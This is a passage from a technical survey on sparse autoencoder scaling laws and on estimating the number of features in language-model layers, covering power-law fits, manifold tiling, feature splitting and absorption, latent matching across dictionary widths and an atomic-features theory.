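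A newer fit covers a narrower range of widths but separates the effect of width from the effect of data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained 96 BatchTopK dictionaries with 16,000 to 128,000 latents on a middle layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with k set to 32. For each amount of training, they varied how many different activations the dictionary saw, from a fresh one every time to 128 passes over a small set. If N is the width in thousands and T is the number of training tokens in millions, with repeats counting for less than fresh tokens, the unexplained share of the variance is

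E = 0.240 + 0.328 N^(−0.486) + 0.440 T^(−0.477)

Halving the width term takes 4.2 times as many latents in this fit and 71 times as many in the GPT-4 formula at the same k.

### What the constant floor means

Llama's features might run out sooner than GPT-4's, but part of the gap may come from the fitting, because a floor and an exponent are hard to separate when the widths span less than a factor of ten. A higher assumed floor leaves less error for the width term to explain, so that term has to fall faster. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted dictionaries at three layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B with and without a floor in the formula. The exponent was 0.38 to 0.40 with a floor and 0.12 to 0.23 without one. At those exponents, halving the error takes 20 to 320 times as many latents if there is no floor, while halving the part above a floor takes about six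 times as many.

The floors are no more stable. The floor in Gao and colleagues' compute formula is 0.09, but the floor in their width formula is 0.15 even with 1,000 active latents, and higher with fewer. Koriagin and colleagues' floor of 0.240 applies only at k = 32. In the same study, a JumpReLU dictionary with only 32,000 latents reached a lower error, 0.237, by using more latents at a time, about 100 per token.

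There is also reason to think that the floor at unlimited width is zero. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, because it could have a latent pointing in every possible direction. We would learn nothing about the model's features from such a dictionary. A fitted floor is therefore best understood as the level that error appears to be approaching over the widths tried so far.

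Gao and colleagues suspected that some of the remaining error is unstructured noise, which a dictionary can barely compress. Zaher and colleagues recount a test in which Gao's team trained dictionaries on pure random noise and found a width exponent of 0.04, against about 0.26 for activations from the small model GPT-2. At an exponent of 0.04, halving the error takes more than 30 million times as many latents, so error from noise would look constant in any real experiment. Error from a large set of extremely rare features could look nearly constant too. The curve alone therefore can't show whether the remaining error comes from noise, which would add nothing to the feature count, or from rare features, which might add billions.

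### A count based on how often features occur

The simplest theory that produces a power law assumes that features differ only in frequency. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat the dictionary as a fixed number of latents, N, to divide among features. They adapted the approach from Ari Brill's model of how neural networks improve with size.

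In the basic version, feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, always with strength 1, and its direction is perpendicular to those of all other features. A feature with no latent adds 1 to the reconstruction error whenever it is present. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly but adds a small sparsity penalty, and a second latent for the same feature doesn't help. The best dictionary therefore has one latent for each of the N most common features.

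Now number the features from most to least common and suppose that their frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ = c i^(−(1+a)), with a above zero. The error from all the missing features is then

c [(N+1)^(−(1+a)) + (N+2)^(−(1+a)) + …] ≈ (c/a) N^(−a)

The error from missing features falls as a power of the width, with exponent a, even though each added latent represents exactly one new feature. Halving this error requires multiplying the width by 2^(1/a), which is about 3.2 if a is 0.6.

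Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet acquire latents for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur in the data, so even a very wide dictionary can lack latents for some London boroughs. Michaud and colleagues cite this finding, which fits the theory.

As a way to count, however, the theory has an awkward consequence. The missing tail never reaches zero at any finite width, so a pure power law implies an endless list of ever rarer features. A finite number appears only after someone decides how much to ignore. One option is to tolerate a certain share of missed feature occurrences. If the power law held from the most common feature onwards, the dictionary would need these widths:

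| Exponent a | Extra width to halve the tail | 10% missed | 1% missed | 0.1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 27 | 1,270 | 59,000 |
| 0.34 | 7.7 times | 500 | 440,000 | 390 million |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 57,000 | 5.7 billion | 570 trillion |

The estimated count ranges from 27 to 570 trillion, and neither the exponent nor the right tolerance is known. Koriagin and colleagues' fit also gives very different counts depending on the tolerance. With unlimited data, a dictionary would need 1.3 million latents to come within one percentage point of the maximum explained variance, and 150 million to come within a tenth of a point.

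The other option is a frequency cutoff. The number of features that occur on at least a fraction q of inputs is (c/q)^(1/(1+a)), so lowering the cutoff a thousandfold multiplies the count by 75 if a is 0.6 and by 316 if a is 0.2. This option seems more natural because the training data already impose a cutoff. Koriagin and colleagues note that a feature with frequency p is absent from a sample of U independent activations with probability (1 − p)^U. Their largest training budget is 1.28 billion tokens. A feature that occurs once per billion tokens would be absent from 28% of samples that size, and no dictionary could learn it from those samples. The cutoff also makes the count depend on the domain. For example, the name of an obscure enzyme might occur once per billion tokens of web text and once per hundred thousand tokens of biochemistry.

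### Whether frequencies follow the assumed power law

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate a by ranking the latents of Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they activate. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell with rank as a power law, with a slope of −0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of 32,000. From this they infer that a is about 0.5 to 0.7, if latents match features one to one.

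That inference looks like a mistake. In their model the slope is −(1 + a), so the measured slopes would give negative values of a, −0.26 and −0.43. Frequencies that fall this slowly have an infinite sum if the list never ends. But the sum of all the frequencies is the average number of features active on an input, which is finite, so the true list must either end or fall more steeply beyond the measured ranks. A dictionary of 16,000 latents can't show where that happens. The value of 0.6 is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

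The most common features do not fit a steep power law either. No feature can appear in more than 100% of inputs, so with a = 0.6 the frequencies add up to at most 2.3 active features per input. Experimenters routinely use 32 or 64 active latents and still leave a fifth or more of the variance unexplained. The power law can therefore describe only the rarer features, and the frequencies of the common ones must fall off much more slowly. That would change all the widths in the table above, but not how many times wider a dictionary must be to halve the tail once only rare features remain in it.

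Michaud and colleagues offer a second estimate of a, which they call highly speculative. If a language model improves with size by learning increasingly rare features, the exponent of its scaling law should equal a. Published exponents for model size are 0.07 and 0.34. At 0.07, halving the missing tail would take about 20,000 times as many latents.

Data requirements provide a further check. In the model, the rarest feature a dictionary covers has a frequency proportional to N^(−(1+a)), so the number of tokens needed to see it a fixed number of times grows as N^(1+a). With a at 0.6, a dictionary eight times as wide should need 28 times as many different tokens. Koriagin and colleagues found that 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million different activations to come close to their best result, and 128,000 latents needed 160 to 320 million, which is 4 to 16 times as many. This is consistent with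 an a of 0.2, which predicts 12 times as many. The test is lenient, though, because a dictionary can miss many rare features and still come close to its best explained variance.

Gao and colleagues found an even slower increase. For GPT-4, the number of tokens their dictionaries needed to converge grew only as N^0.65, so wider dictionaries needed fewer tokens per latent. They note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, since each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra latent learns a rarer feature than the last. Some of the extra latents may instead describe common features in more detail.

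### When latents accumulate on manifolds

Extra latents can capture finer detail in a feature manifold, which is a feature with several dimensions, such as the circle for days of the week. A dictionary can cover the circle with a few latents or with many, each active on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents had tiled it. A dictionary that uses this many latents on common manifolds might never represent the rare features.

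To see how serious this could be, suppose that giving m latents to a feature reduces its loss to m^(−b). The dictionary now has to choose the numbers mᵢ to minimise the sum of pᵢ mᵢ^(−b), with N latents in total. At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so the benefit of one more latent, b pᵢ mᵢ^(−(1+b)), must be equal for all features. This gives

mᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b)) ∝ i^(−g), where g = (1+a)/(1+b)

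If b is larger than a, then g is below 1. The most common features take a shrinking share of the dictionary as it widens, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to N, and error falls as N^(−a), as it does without manifolds.

If b is smaller than a, then g is above 1 and each common feature keeps a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary widens. The rarest discovered feature gets about one latent. Its rank equals the number of discovered features, which grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)), while error falls as N^(−b). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, for example, the number of features grows as N^0.7. A dictionary of a million latents would find about 7,000 features, and one of 100 million would find about 190,000. In both cases, a third of the latents would go to the most common feature.

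The error follows a power law in both cases, so a straight line on a log-log plot is not evidence that new latents represent new features.

One manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed exactly one latent, with a = 0.5. When b was much smaller than a, 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A hand calculation with b = 0.05 gives about the same result. The dictionary stops adding latents to the manifold when the gain from one more, 0.05 m^(−1.05), equals the frequency of the next undiscovered feature, D^(−1.5), where m is the number of latents on the manifold and D is the number of features found so far. If m + D is 100 million, D is about 2.9 million, and the other 97% of the latents go to the manifold.

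How fast the loss falls on a manifold depends on its shape. Michaud and colleagues measured b at roughly 0.05 for points on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. That is below both exponents for language models, 0.07 and 0.34, so features shaped like these spheres would put real dictionaries in the bad regime.

Michaud and colleagues doubt that real features are shaped like this, because features usually vary in strength as well as in kind. When they varied the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the sparse autoencoders stopped improving beyond about two latents per dimension. The autoencoders had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis. The same happened with JumpReLU. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against severe tiling in practice.

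Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in real dictionaries. Latents packed tightly along a manifold should have nearly parallel directions, but few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries did, though some dictionaries contained 10 to 100 that were almost parallel to another. In one dictionary they examined closely, the neighbour of each such latent was dead, and many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or letters. They wondered whether these latents had begun to tile a manifold before the duplicates died during training. In Inception-v1, an image model, many more latents had nearly parallel neighbours, although these could be plain duplicates. They leave open whether real dictionaries scale badly.

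### How real dictionaries cover manifolds

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents acts as a coordinate system for the whole manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and hardly any are active together. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

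The choice of k can determine which of these occurs. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, and trained dictionaries of 512 latents on them. The dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four active latents. The shapes shattered with fewer active latents and became diluted with more. The same data could therefore take up different numbers of latents depending on the experimenter's choice of k.

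They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active latents, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each of several known manifolds, such as years, colours and temperatures, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of latents a coordinate system would need, which indicates dilution. On the years manifold, most dictionaries had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which were active once every ten years. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

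These results make it likely that a dictionary's width overstates the number of features, because one manifold can occupy many latents. They don't show the runaway accumulation seen in the simulation, where a single manifold occupied almost 100 million latents. To correct a count, we would need to know what share of all latents belongs to manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues tested only a few chosen concepts, so their results don't give that share.

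One could instead count groups of latents. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to activate together or exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. Without being told what to look for, the method recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for degrees of measurement uncertainty in science. Comparing the latents' directions worked much less well, since latents for different parts of one manifold may point in quite different directions. For the same reason, Michaud and colleagues' search for parallel neighbours could have missed manifolds that a dictionary covers sparsely. Bhalla and colleagues regard their grouping method as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

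### Curvature and differences between layers

The fits for GPT-4, Claude and Llama each describe a single layer. Zaher and colleagues compared layers, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries that cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they estimated an exponent for how fast error falls with width when 50 latents are active. The exponent was high at the input, low in the middle layers, and highest about five-sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of Gao and colleagues' value for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues had therefore happened to measure a layer where widening a dictionary reduces error faster than in most others.

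Zaher and colleagues argue that the shape of the activations explains this pattern, and that dimension and curvature should have separate effects. Tiling a higher-dimensional surface equally finely takes many more latents, so error should fall more slowly with width. Curvature matters because any k active latents span a flat space. A curved surface with d dimensions can bend into as many as d(d+1)/2 further directions, so a code can follow both the surface and its bending only if k is at least d + d(d+1)/2. For k = 50, d can be at most 8, but the estimates for the layers they studied most closely were 15 to 26.

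They tested the two effects on 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions and varying amounts of curvature, training dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 latents on each. Among curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width, and dimension explained 23%. On completely flat surfaces, the dictionaries had almost no reconstruction error.

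The evidence from Gemma is less direct. In the 9B model, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. But neighbouring layers resemble each other, so almost anything that changes smoothly through the network would correlate with the exponent. Zaher and colleagues therefore left out blocks of adjacent layers and predicted their exponents from the other layers. Dimension and curvature together predicted these exponents well, with R² values of 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger, while curves based only on a layer's position did badly. In another test, however, they first fitted a flexible curve relating the exponent to layer position, and geometry could not predict the remaining variation.

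The dimension estimates for the Gemma layers come from TwoNN, which Schulte and Rügamer argue is unreliable for this kind of comparison between layers. The artificial surfaces have a known dimension, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than the Gemma layers.

It is doubtful that curvature creates a true floor. The abstract of *The Geometric Wall* on the ICML conference site calls the leftover error irreducible, but the full paper claims only that extra width reduces it slowly over the range of widths that researchers can train. The weaker claim is easier to defend because, with enough latents, each small patch of even a sharply curved surface can have its own latent. Only six layers had dictionaries of enough widths to estimate a floor. In each model, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors.

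Uneven training may also have flattened the Gemma curves. Google trained the dictionaries with a million latents on 16 billion tokens, four times as many as it used for those with 16,000. Gao and colleagues' rule for convergence implies that the million-latent dictionaries needed about 60 billion. An undertrained wide dictionary leaves more error than a fully trained one would, so the curve of error against width flattens much as it would if the layer had few features left to find.

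## Whether larger dictionaries find new features or divide old ones

Comparing dictionaries of different widths latent by latent gives more direct evidence of whether the extra latents in a wider one represent new features or finer pieces of old ones, which a curve of reconstruction error cannot show. If a layer represents a fixed set of features, all dictionaries wide enough to hold the set should contain the same directions. The width beyond which no new directions appear would then be an estimate of F.

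### Matching latents across widths

To run the test, an experimenter trains dictionaries of increasing width on the same activations and, for each direction in a smaller dictionary, finds the most similar direction in a larger one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The experimenter can average these similarities or count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.7. Latents in the larger dictionary that match nothing in the smaller one are candidates for new features.

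Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed this method in Conjecture's 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They reasoned that two flawed dictionaries usually have different flaws, so a direction that appears in both is probably real.

They first tested the method on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 512 features in random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered almost all 512 directions when the sparsity penalty was suitable. Dead latents began to appear once a dictionary was wider than the true number of features, which gave a second way to find the right width. A third way was to look for widths at which the loss barely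 changed over a range of sparsity penalties.

Agreement between dictionaries was a weak guide to completeness. On the artificial data, dictionaries with half as many latents as there were features seem to have agreed with larger ones at least as well as dictionaries of the right size did. A small dictionary probably learns the most common features, which the larger ones also contain. High agreement therefore shows that the directions found are stable, but it doesn't show how many are still missing.

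The team then trained dictionaries on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, and the three methods gave inconsistent results. Even the widest dictionaries had no dead latents, which suggested more than 100,000 features. The loss dropped sharply at about 1,000 latents and levelled off at around 32,000. Dictionaries of different widths matched poorly throughout. One of the researchers later regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 because many readers took it too seriously.

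The dictionaries were probably undertrained. *Minor sparse coding update*, a follow-up by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge in early 2023, used a tiny model with a 64-neuron layer instead. This time the results looked much more like those from artificial data, and the team very tentatively estimated that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features. They also tried to describe a random sample of 31 latents. One responded to the full stop after "Mr" or "Dr" and another to the 9 in dates from the 1900s, but about six each seemed to respond to unrelated things.

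Another early attempt shows that matching can also undercount features. The post *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* compares two dictionaries trained on a 2,048-neuron layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. It reports more than 600 features but estimates that 8,000 to 16,000 are learnable. Most of the poorly matched latents first examined were dead, but dictionaries trained on more data contained further latents that looked meaningful and had no counterpart in the other dictionary.

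### Splitting and absorption

Matches between dictionaries are hard to count because a latent in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one, instead of surviving unchanged or disappearing. This is called feature splitting. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons. In a typical case of splitting, one latent in a smaller dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

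Days of the week split in the same way. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found one weekday latent in a 768-latent dictionary for GPT-2. A 49,152-latent dictionary had separate latents for the individual days and a few that covered several days. The original latent's direction was close to the average of the single-day directions.

In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives an example with words that begin with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent detected 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". In a dictionary of 2,048, the best latent for words beginning with "a" detected only 24% of the "ab" words and 34% of the "ap" words, although it still detected every word beginning with "ah".

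The larger dictionary had a separate latent for "ab", whose direction was a mixture of about 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a". When that latent was active, it supplied some of the "a" direction, so the autoencoder could leave the general "a" latent off and use its limited number of active latents elsewhere. Anyone looking for a "begins with a" feature in this dictionary would find a latent with unexplained exceptions.

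Mixtures like this also make it harder to match latents between dictionaries. If the underlying directions are nearly perpendicular, the "ab" latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the 512-latent dictionary's "a" latent. At a threshold of 0.7 it would count as entirely new, even though it represents part of what the old latent represented.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that if a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, and some features are correlated, it mixes components of the correlated features together. They consider both conditions almost certain to hold in language models. A direction that changes as the dictionary widens may therefore have been a mixture of features in the smaller dictionary.

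### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested what each latent in a larger dictionary contributes by adding it to a smaller dictionary, without retraining, and measuring the reconstruction error. They call this stitching. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the latent's information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

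Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. They call a latent novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2. The others are reconstruction latents, which mostly restate what the smaller dictionary already represents. Bussmann and Leask published the results of adding each of 1,536 latents to a dictionary of 768:

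| Highest similarity to the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) are novel when judged by similarity, while 909 (59%) reduce the smaller dictionary's error when added to it. One of the clearest examples of a novel latent responds to "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents together reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%.

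This suggests that most of the added latents capture new information, at least at this small scale. The other 879 latents capture much the same information as the original 768, so splitting accounts for perhaps 111 of the 768 added.

Bussmann and Leask also used the method to build a combined dictionary. They started with the 768 latents and added from each wider dictionary only the latents whose similarity to everything already collected was below 0.7. After the dictionary of 49,152 latents, they had about 40,000 distinct directions. About 41% of the latents in the five dictionaries wider than 1,536 were therefore new, barely less than the 43% in the first step. If GPT-2's features had been running out, the share should have fallen further.

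Some of those directions are probably not new features. Dictionaries of the same width also differ when trained from different random seeds, and a split latent can easily fall below the threshold. At a similarity of 0.7, half of a direction's squared length is perpendicular to its match. The combined dictionary reconstructed activations better than an ordinary one of 98,304 latents, but the comparison is unfair because it also used many more active latents per input.

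### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger dictionaries were combining features as well as splitting them. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower sparsity penalty, although it contains no new information.

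Counting combinations as separate features could inflate the total far more than splitting does. For example, 100 colours and 100 shapes make 200 features but 10,000 possible combinations.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. They tried to rebuild each direction in the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents from about four of the meta-SAE's 2,304 latents. The components of a latent that responded to Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, words starting with "R" and references to Ireland, among others.

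To test whether such breakdowns are meaningful, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's components and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The components also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of about the same width. Replacing them with their nearest equivalents from that dictionary made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

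Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible features, because narrow dictionaries miss information and wide ones contain features that are combinations of simpler ones. They recommend trying several widths and choosing whichever works best for the task.

The evidence that smaller dictionaries miss features seems stronger than the evidence that latents are combinations of simpler features. The meta-SAE's components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions of the 49,152 latents, so a model could well have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction happens to overlap with those for "scientist" and "Germany". The experiments also covered only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and no dictionaries with millions of latents.

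### Choosing the width with the shortest description

If reconstruction always improves with width, choosing a width requires a penalty for extra latents. The minimum description length principle provides one by treating a dictionary as a code for sending activations. The sender has to specify which latents are active, their values and the remaining error. A wider dictionary leaves less error to send, but identifying each active latent takes more bits because there are more to choose from.

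Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed this approach for sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). They tried it on images of handwritten digits, where the shortest descriptions used latents for sizeable line segments. Latents for whole memorised digits made the dictionary too long, and with latents for tiny fragments, each image needed too many.

The published figures for Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries allow a rough version of the calculation for a language model. Choosing k active latents out of N takes log₂ of the number of possible choices. Suppose each active value takes 8 bits and the remaining error looks like random noise spread over GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Halving the squared error then saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits. The results for four of the seven doublings are:

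| Change in width | Extra bits for the latents | Bits saved on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 to 1,536 | 93 | 113 |
| 6,144 to 12,288 | 46 | 61 |
| 24,576 to 49,152 | 34 | 52 |
| 49,152 to 98,304 | 71 | 33 |

Every doubling up to 49,152 shortens the description, and the last one lengthens it. The shortest description therefore uses about 49,000 latents.

Leask and colleagues partly decomposed the latents of this same dictionary into a few thousand components, so the most compact code for activations may still contain many combinations of components, and its width is not a count of GPT-2's features. The best width also depends on how many activations the sender describes, because the sender must transmit the dictionary too. At 16 bits per number, a dictionary of 49,152 latents takes about 600 million bits. Spread over 300 million activations, that adds 2 bits to each, which doesn't change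 the best width. With only 10 million activations, it adds 60 bits to each, and the best width falls to 24,576.

### The atomic theory

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue that models have a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms, and that wider dictionaries find more of them. Their theory challenges the view that a dictionary's contents depend mainly on its width.

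They start from the uniqueness theorem that makes F well defined. Under its assumptions, any exact dictionary with fewer latents than atoms must use at least 2k latents on some input.

A related theorem in the paper sets a much higher minimum number of active latents for almost any arrangement of directions. To describe every input exactly, a dictionary with a fraction r fewer latents than atoms must use at least 1 + r(n − 1) latents on some input, where n is the number of dimensions. If the assumptions hold, a dictionary with a tenth fewer latents than atoms in a 3,072-dimensional layer would need more than 300 active latents on some input, so it could not be both exact and sparse.

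Real dictionaries are not exact and are probably too small. Under the recovery theorem, which covers this case, a dictionary of width N will contain an atom if the atom's frequency exceeds the tail by a constant factor that does not depend on N. The tail is the combined frequency of all atoms after the N most common.

The theorem requires exactly k atoms to be active on every input, and the dictionary must use the same k. The dictionary's error must be within a constant factor of the best possible for its width. Each atom in any pair must sometimes occur without the other, since no method could separate two atoms that always appear together. The strengths of the active atoms must vary fairly evenly over their range.

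Peng, Kleinberg and Garg illustrate the idea with a person who must describe daily life using a small vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent one word for the pair. But describing a tree in a field would then take that word and another meaning "without the sidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". The separate words are worth keeping if the two things sometimes occur apart.

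The theorem guarantees very little in practice. If frequencies fall with rank i as i^(−(1+a)), the number of atoms it covers grows only as N^(a/(1+a)). Ignoring the constant factor, a dictionary with N = 131,072 latents is guaranteed about 80 atoms if a = 0.6 and about seven if a = 0.2. If frequencies fall as slowly as Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope, the theorem guarantees nothing until the dictionary has nearly as many latents as there are atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect that a stronger version is provable.

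### How many directions persist in wider dictionaries

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. For each model, they trained TopK dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on embeddings of about 90 million texts. They then matched latents one to one between dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

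In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions persisted in all five larger dictionaries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that widening a dictionary steadily replaces broad latents with narrower ones. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. Dictionaries trained on different text collections also shared many directions.

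However, the experimenters changed the sparsity along with the width. They set k to 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for those up to 32,768 and 128 for the two widest. To check whether this mattered, they retrained three of the smaller dictionaries with k at 128 and matched them against the same larger ones:

| Width | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
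|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Persistence fell in five of the six cases but remained substantial. The figure of about 70% therefore results partly from the chosen sparsities, and it is also the highest for any width in the table. At a width of 32,768, fewer than half of the directions persisted, even though they had only two larger dictionaries to match.

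The other half were not necessarily artefacts of width. When the team retrained the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 latents with a different random seed, only 54.5% of its directions had a match in the new copy. So making the dictionary up to four times as wide changed it only slightly more than retraining it did.

The results may not hold for the activations that most interpretability research examines. Embeddings mainly let a search system compare whole texts, whereas a language model's activation for a token must also help predict the next token. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing these internal activations next.

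### Parent features that vanish and return

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to absorption as a dictionary widens will return when the dictionary becomes wider still.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg illustrate this with one parent feature, "pet", and two children, "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has only one latent for this family, that latent represents pets in general. With two, the best choice is one for dogs and one for cats, each including some of the "pet" direction, and no latent responds to all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. A third theorem shows that large enough dictionaries recover all three patterns of activity, under conditions similar to those of the recovery theorem.

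They tested this on word prefixes, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they chose the latent that best identified its members on half the data and tested it on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, accuracy was highest at one of the two largest widths.

The latent for words beginning with "a" behaved as predicted. It failed in the dictionary with 2,048 latents, but a latent in the widest Gemini dictionary detected 95% of words beginning with "ab" and 93% of those beginning with "ap". That dictionary also had separate latents for the two-letter prefixes, and their directions no longer included the "a" direction. The team saw the same fall and recovery for some other letters.

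But the fall disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the widest ones. The general latent seems to have vanished because 32 active latents were too few, and returned because the wider dictionaries had 128. Width alone may have had little effect. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge that splitting may come primarily from sparsity limits that are too tight.

This might also explain why Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reached such different conclusions from Leask and colleagues. Leask and colleagues described latents in a wide dictionary as combinations of latents from a narrow one, while Peng and colleagues did the reverse. For example, a latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and they described it as a mixture of separate latents from the 131,072-latent dictionary. Either set of directions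 can be written approximately in terms of the other, so a successful decomposition does not by itself show which set is more basic.

The two groups treated sparsity differently. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries used 35 to 44 active latents per token at every width from 768 to 98,304, so training strongly favored packing several features into one latent in the wider dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that an incorrect L0 produces incorrect latents and that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have an L0 that is too low, which suggests that the problem is common. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on wide GPT-2 dictionaries with several values of k would test this explanation. If Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are right, latents such as the one for Einstein should become harder to decompose as k increases.

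### Whether anyone has observed saturation

To demonstrate saturation, an experimenter would need a series of dictionary widths over which the number of distinct, matched directions stays constant, and the surplus latents should die or duplicate existing ones. Every dictionary would need a suitable k and enough training, and the count should not change much with the random seed or the similarity threshold.

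Dictionaries trained on artificial data come close to this standard. The closest result for a language model is the tentative estimate of 512 to 1,024 features in the 64-neuron layer that Sharkey and colleagues studied. No larger model in these experiments shows a plateau. In GPT-2, about 41% of directions were still new with dictionaries of up to 49,152 latents. In the Gemini embeddings, the number of persistent directions rose from 303 at a dictionary width of 512 to 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768. If the embeddings contained only a few thousand features, that number should have stopped rising.

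If larger dictionaries eventually stop finding new directions, one possible reason is that the remaining features are too rare in the training sample to learn.

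## False and missing features in a dictionary

A dictionary can serve as a census of a layer's features, and like any census it can go wrong in two ways. Some of its entries may be false, because a latent matches no feature of the model or only restates part of one already listed, which is common after splitting and absorption. Other features may be missing, because no latent represents them. Suppose that a dictionary has N working latents, that a share f of them are false, and that the others cover a share c of the layer's features. Then

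F = N(1 − f)/c
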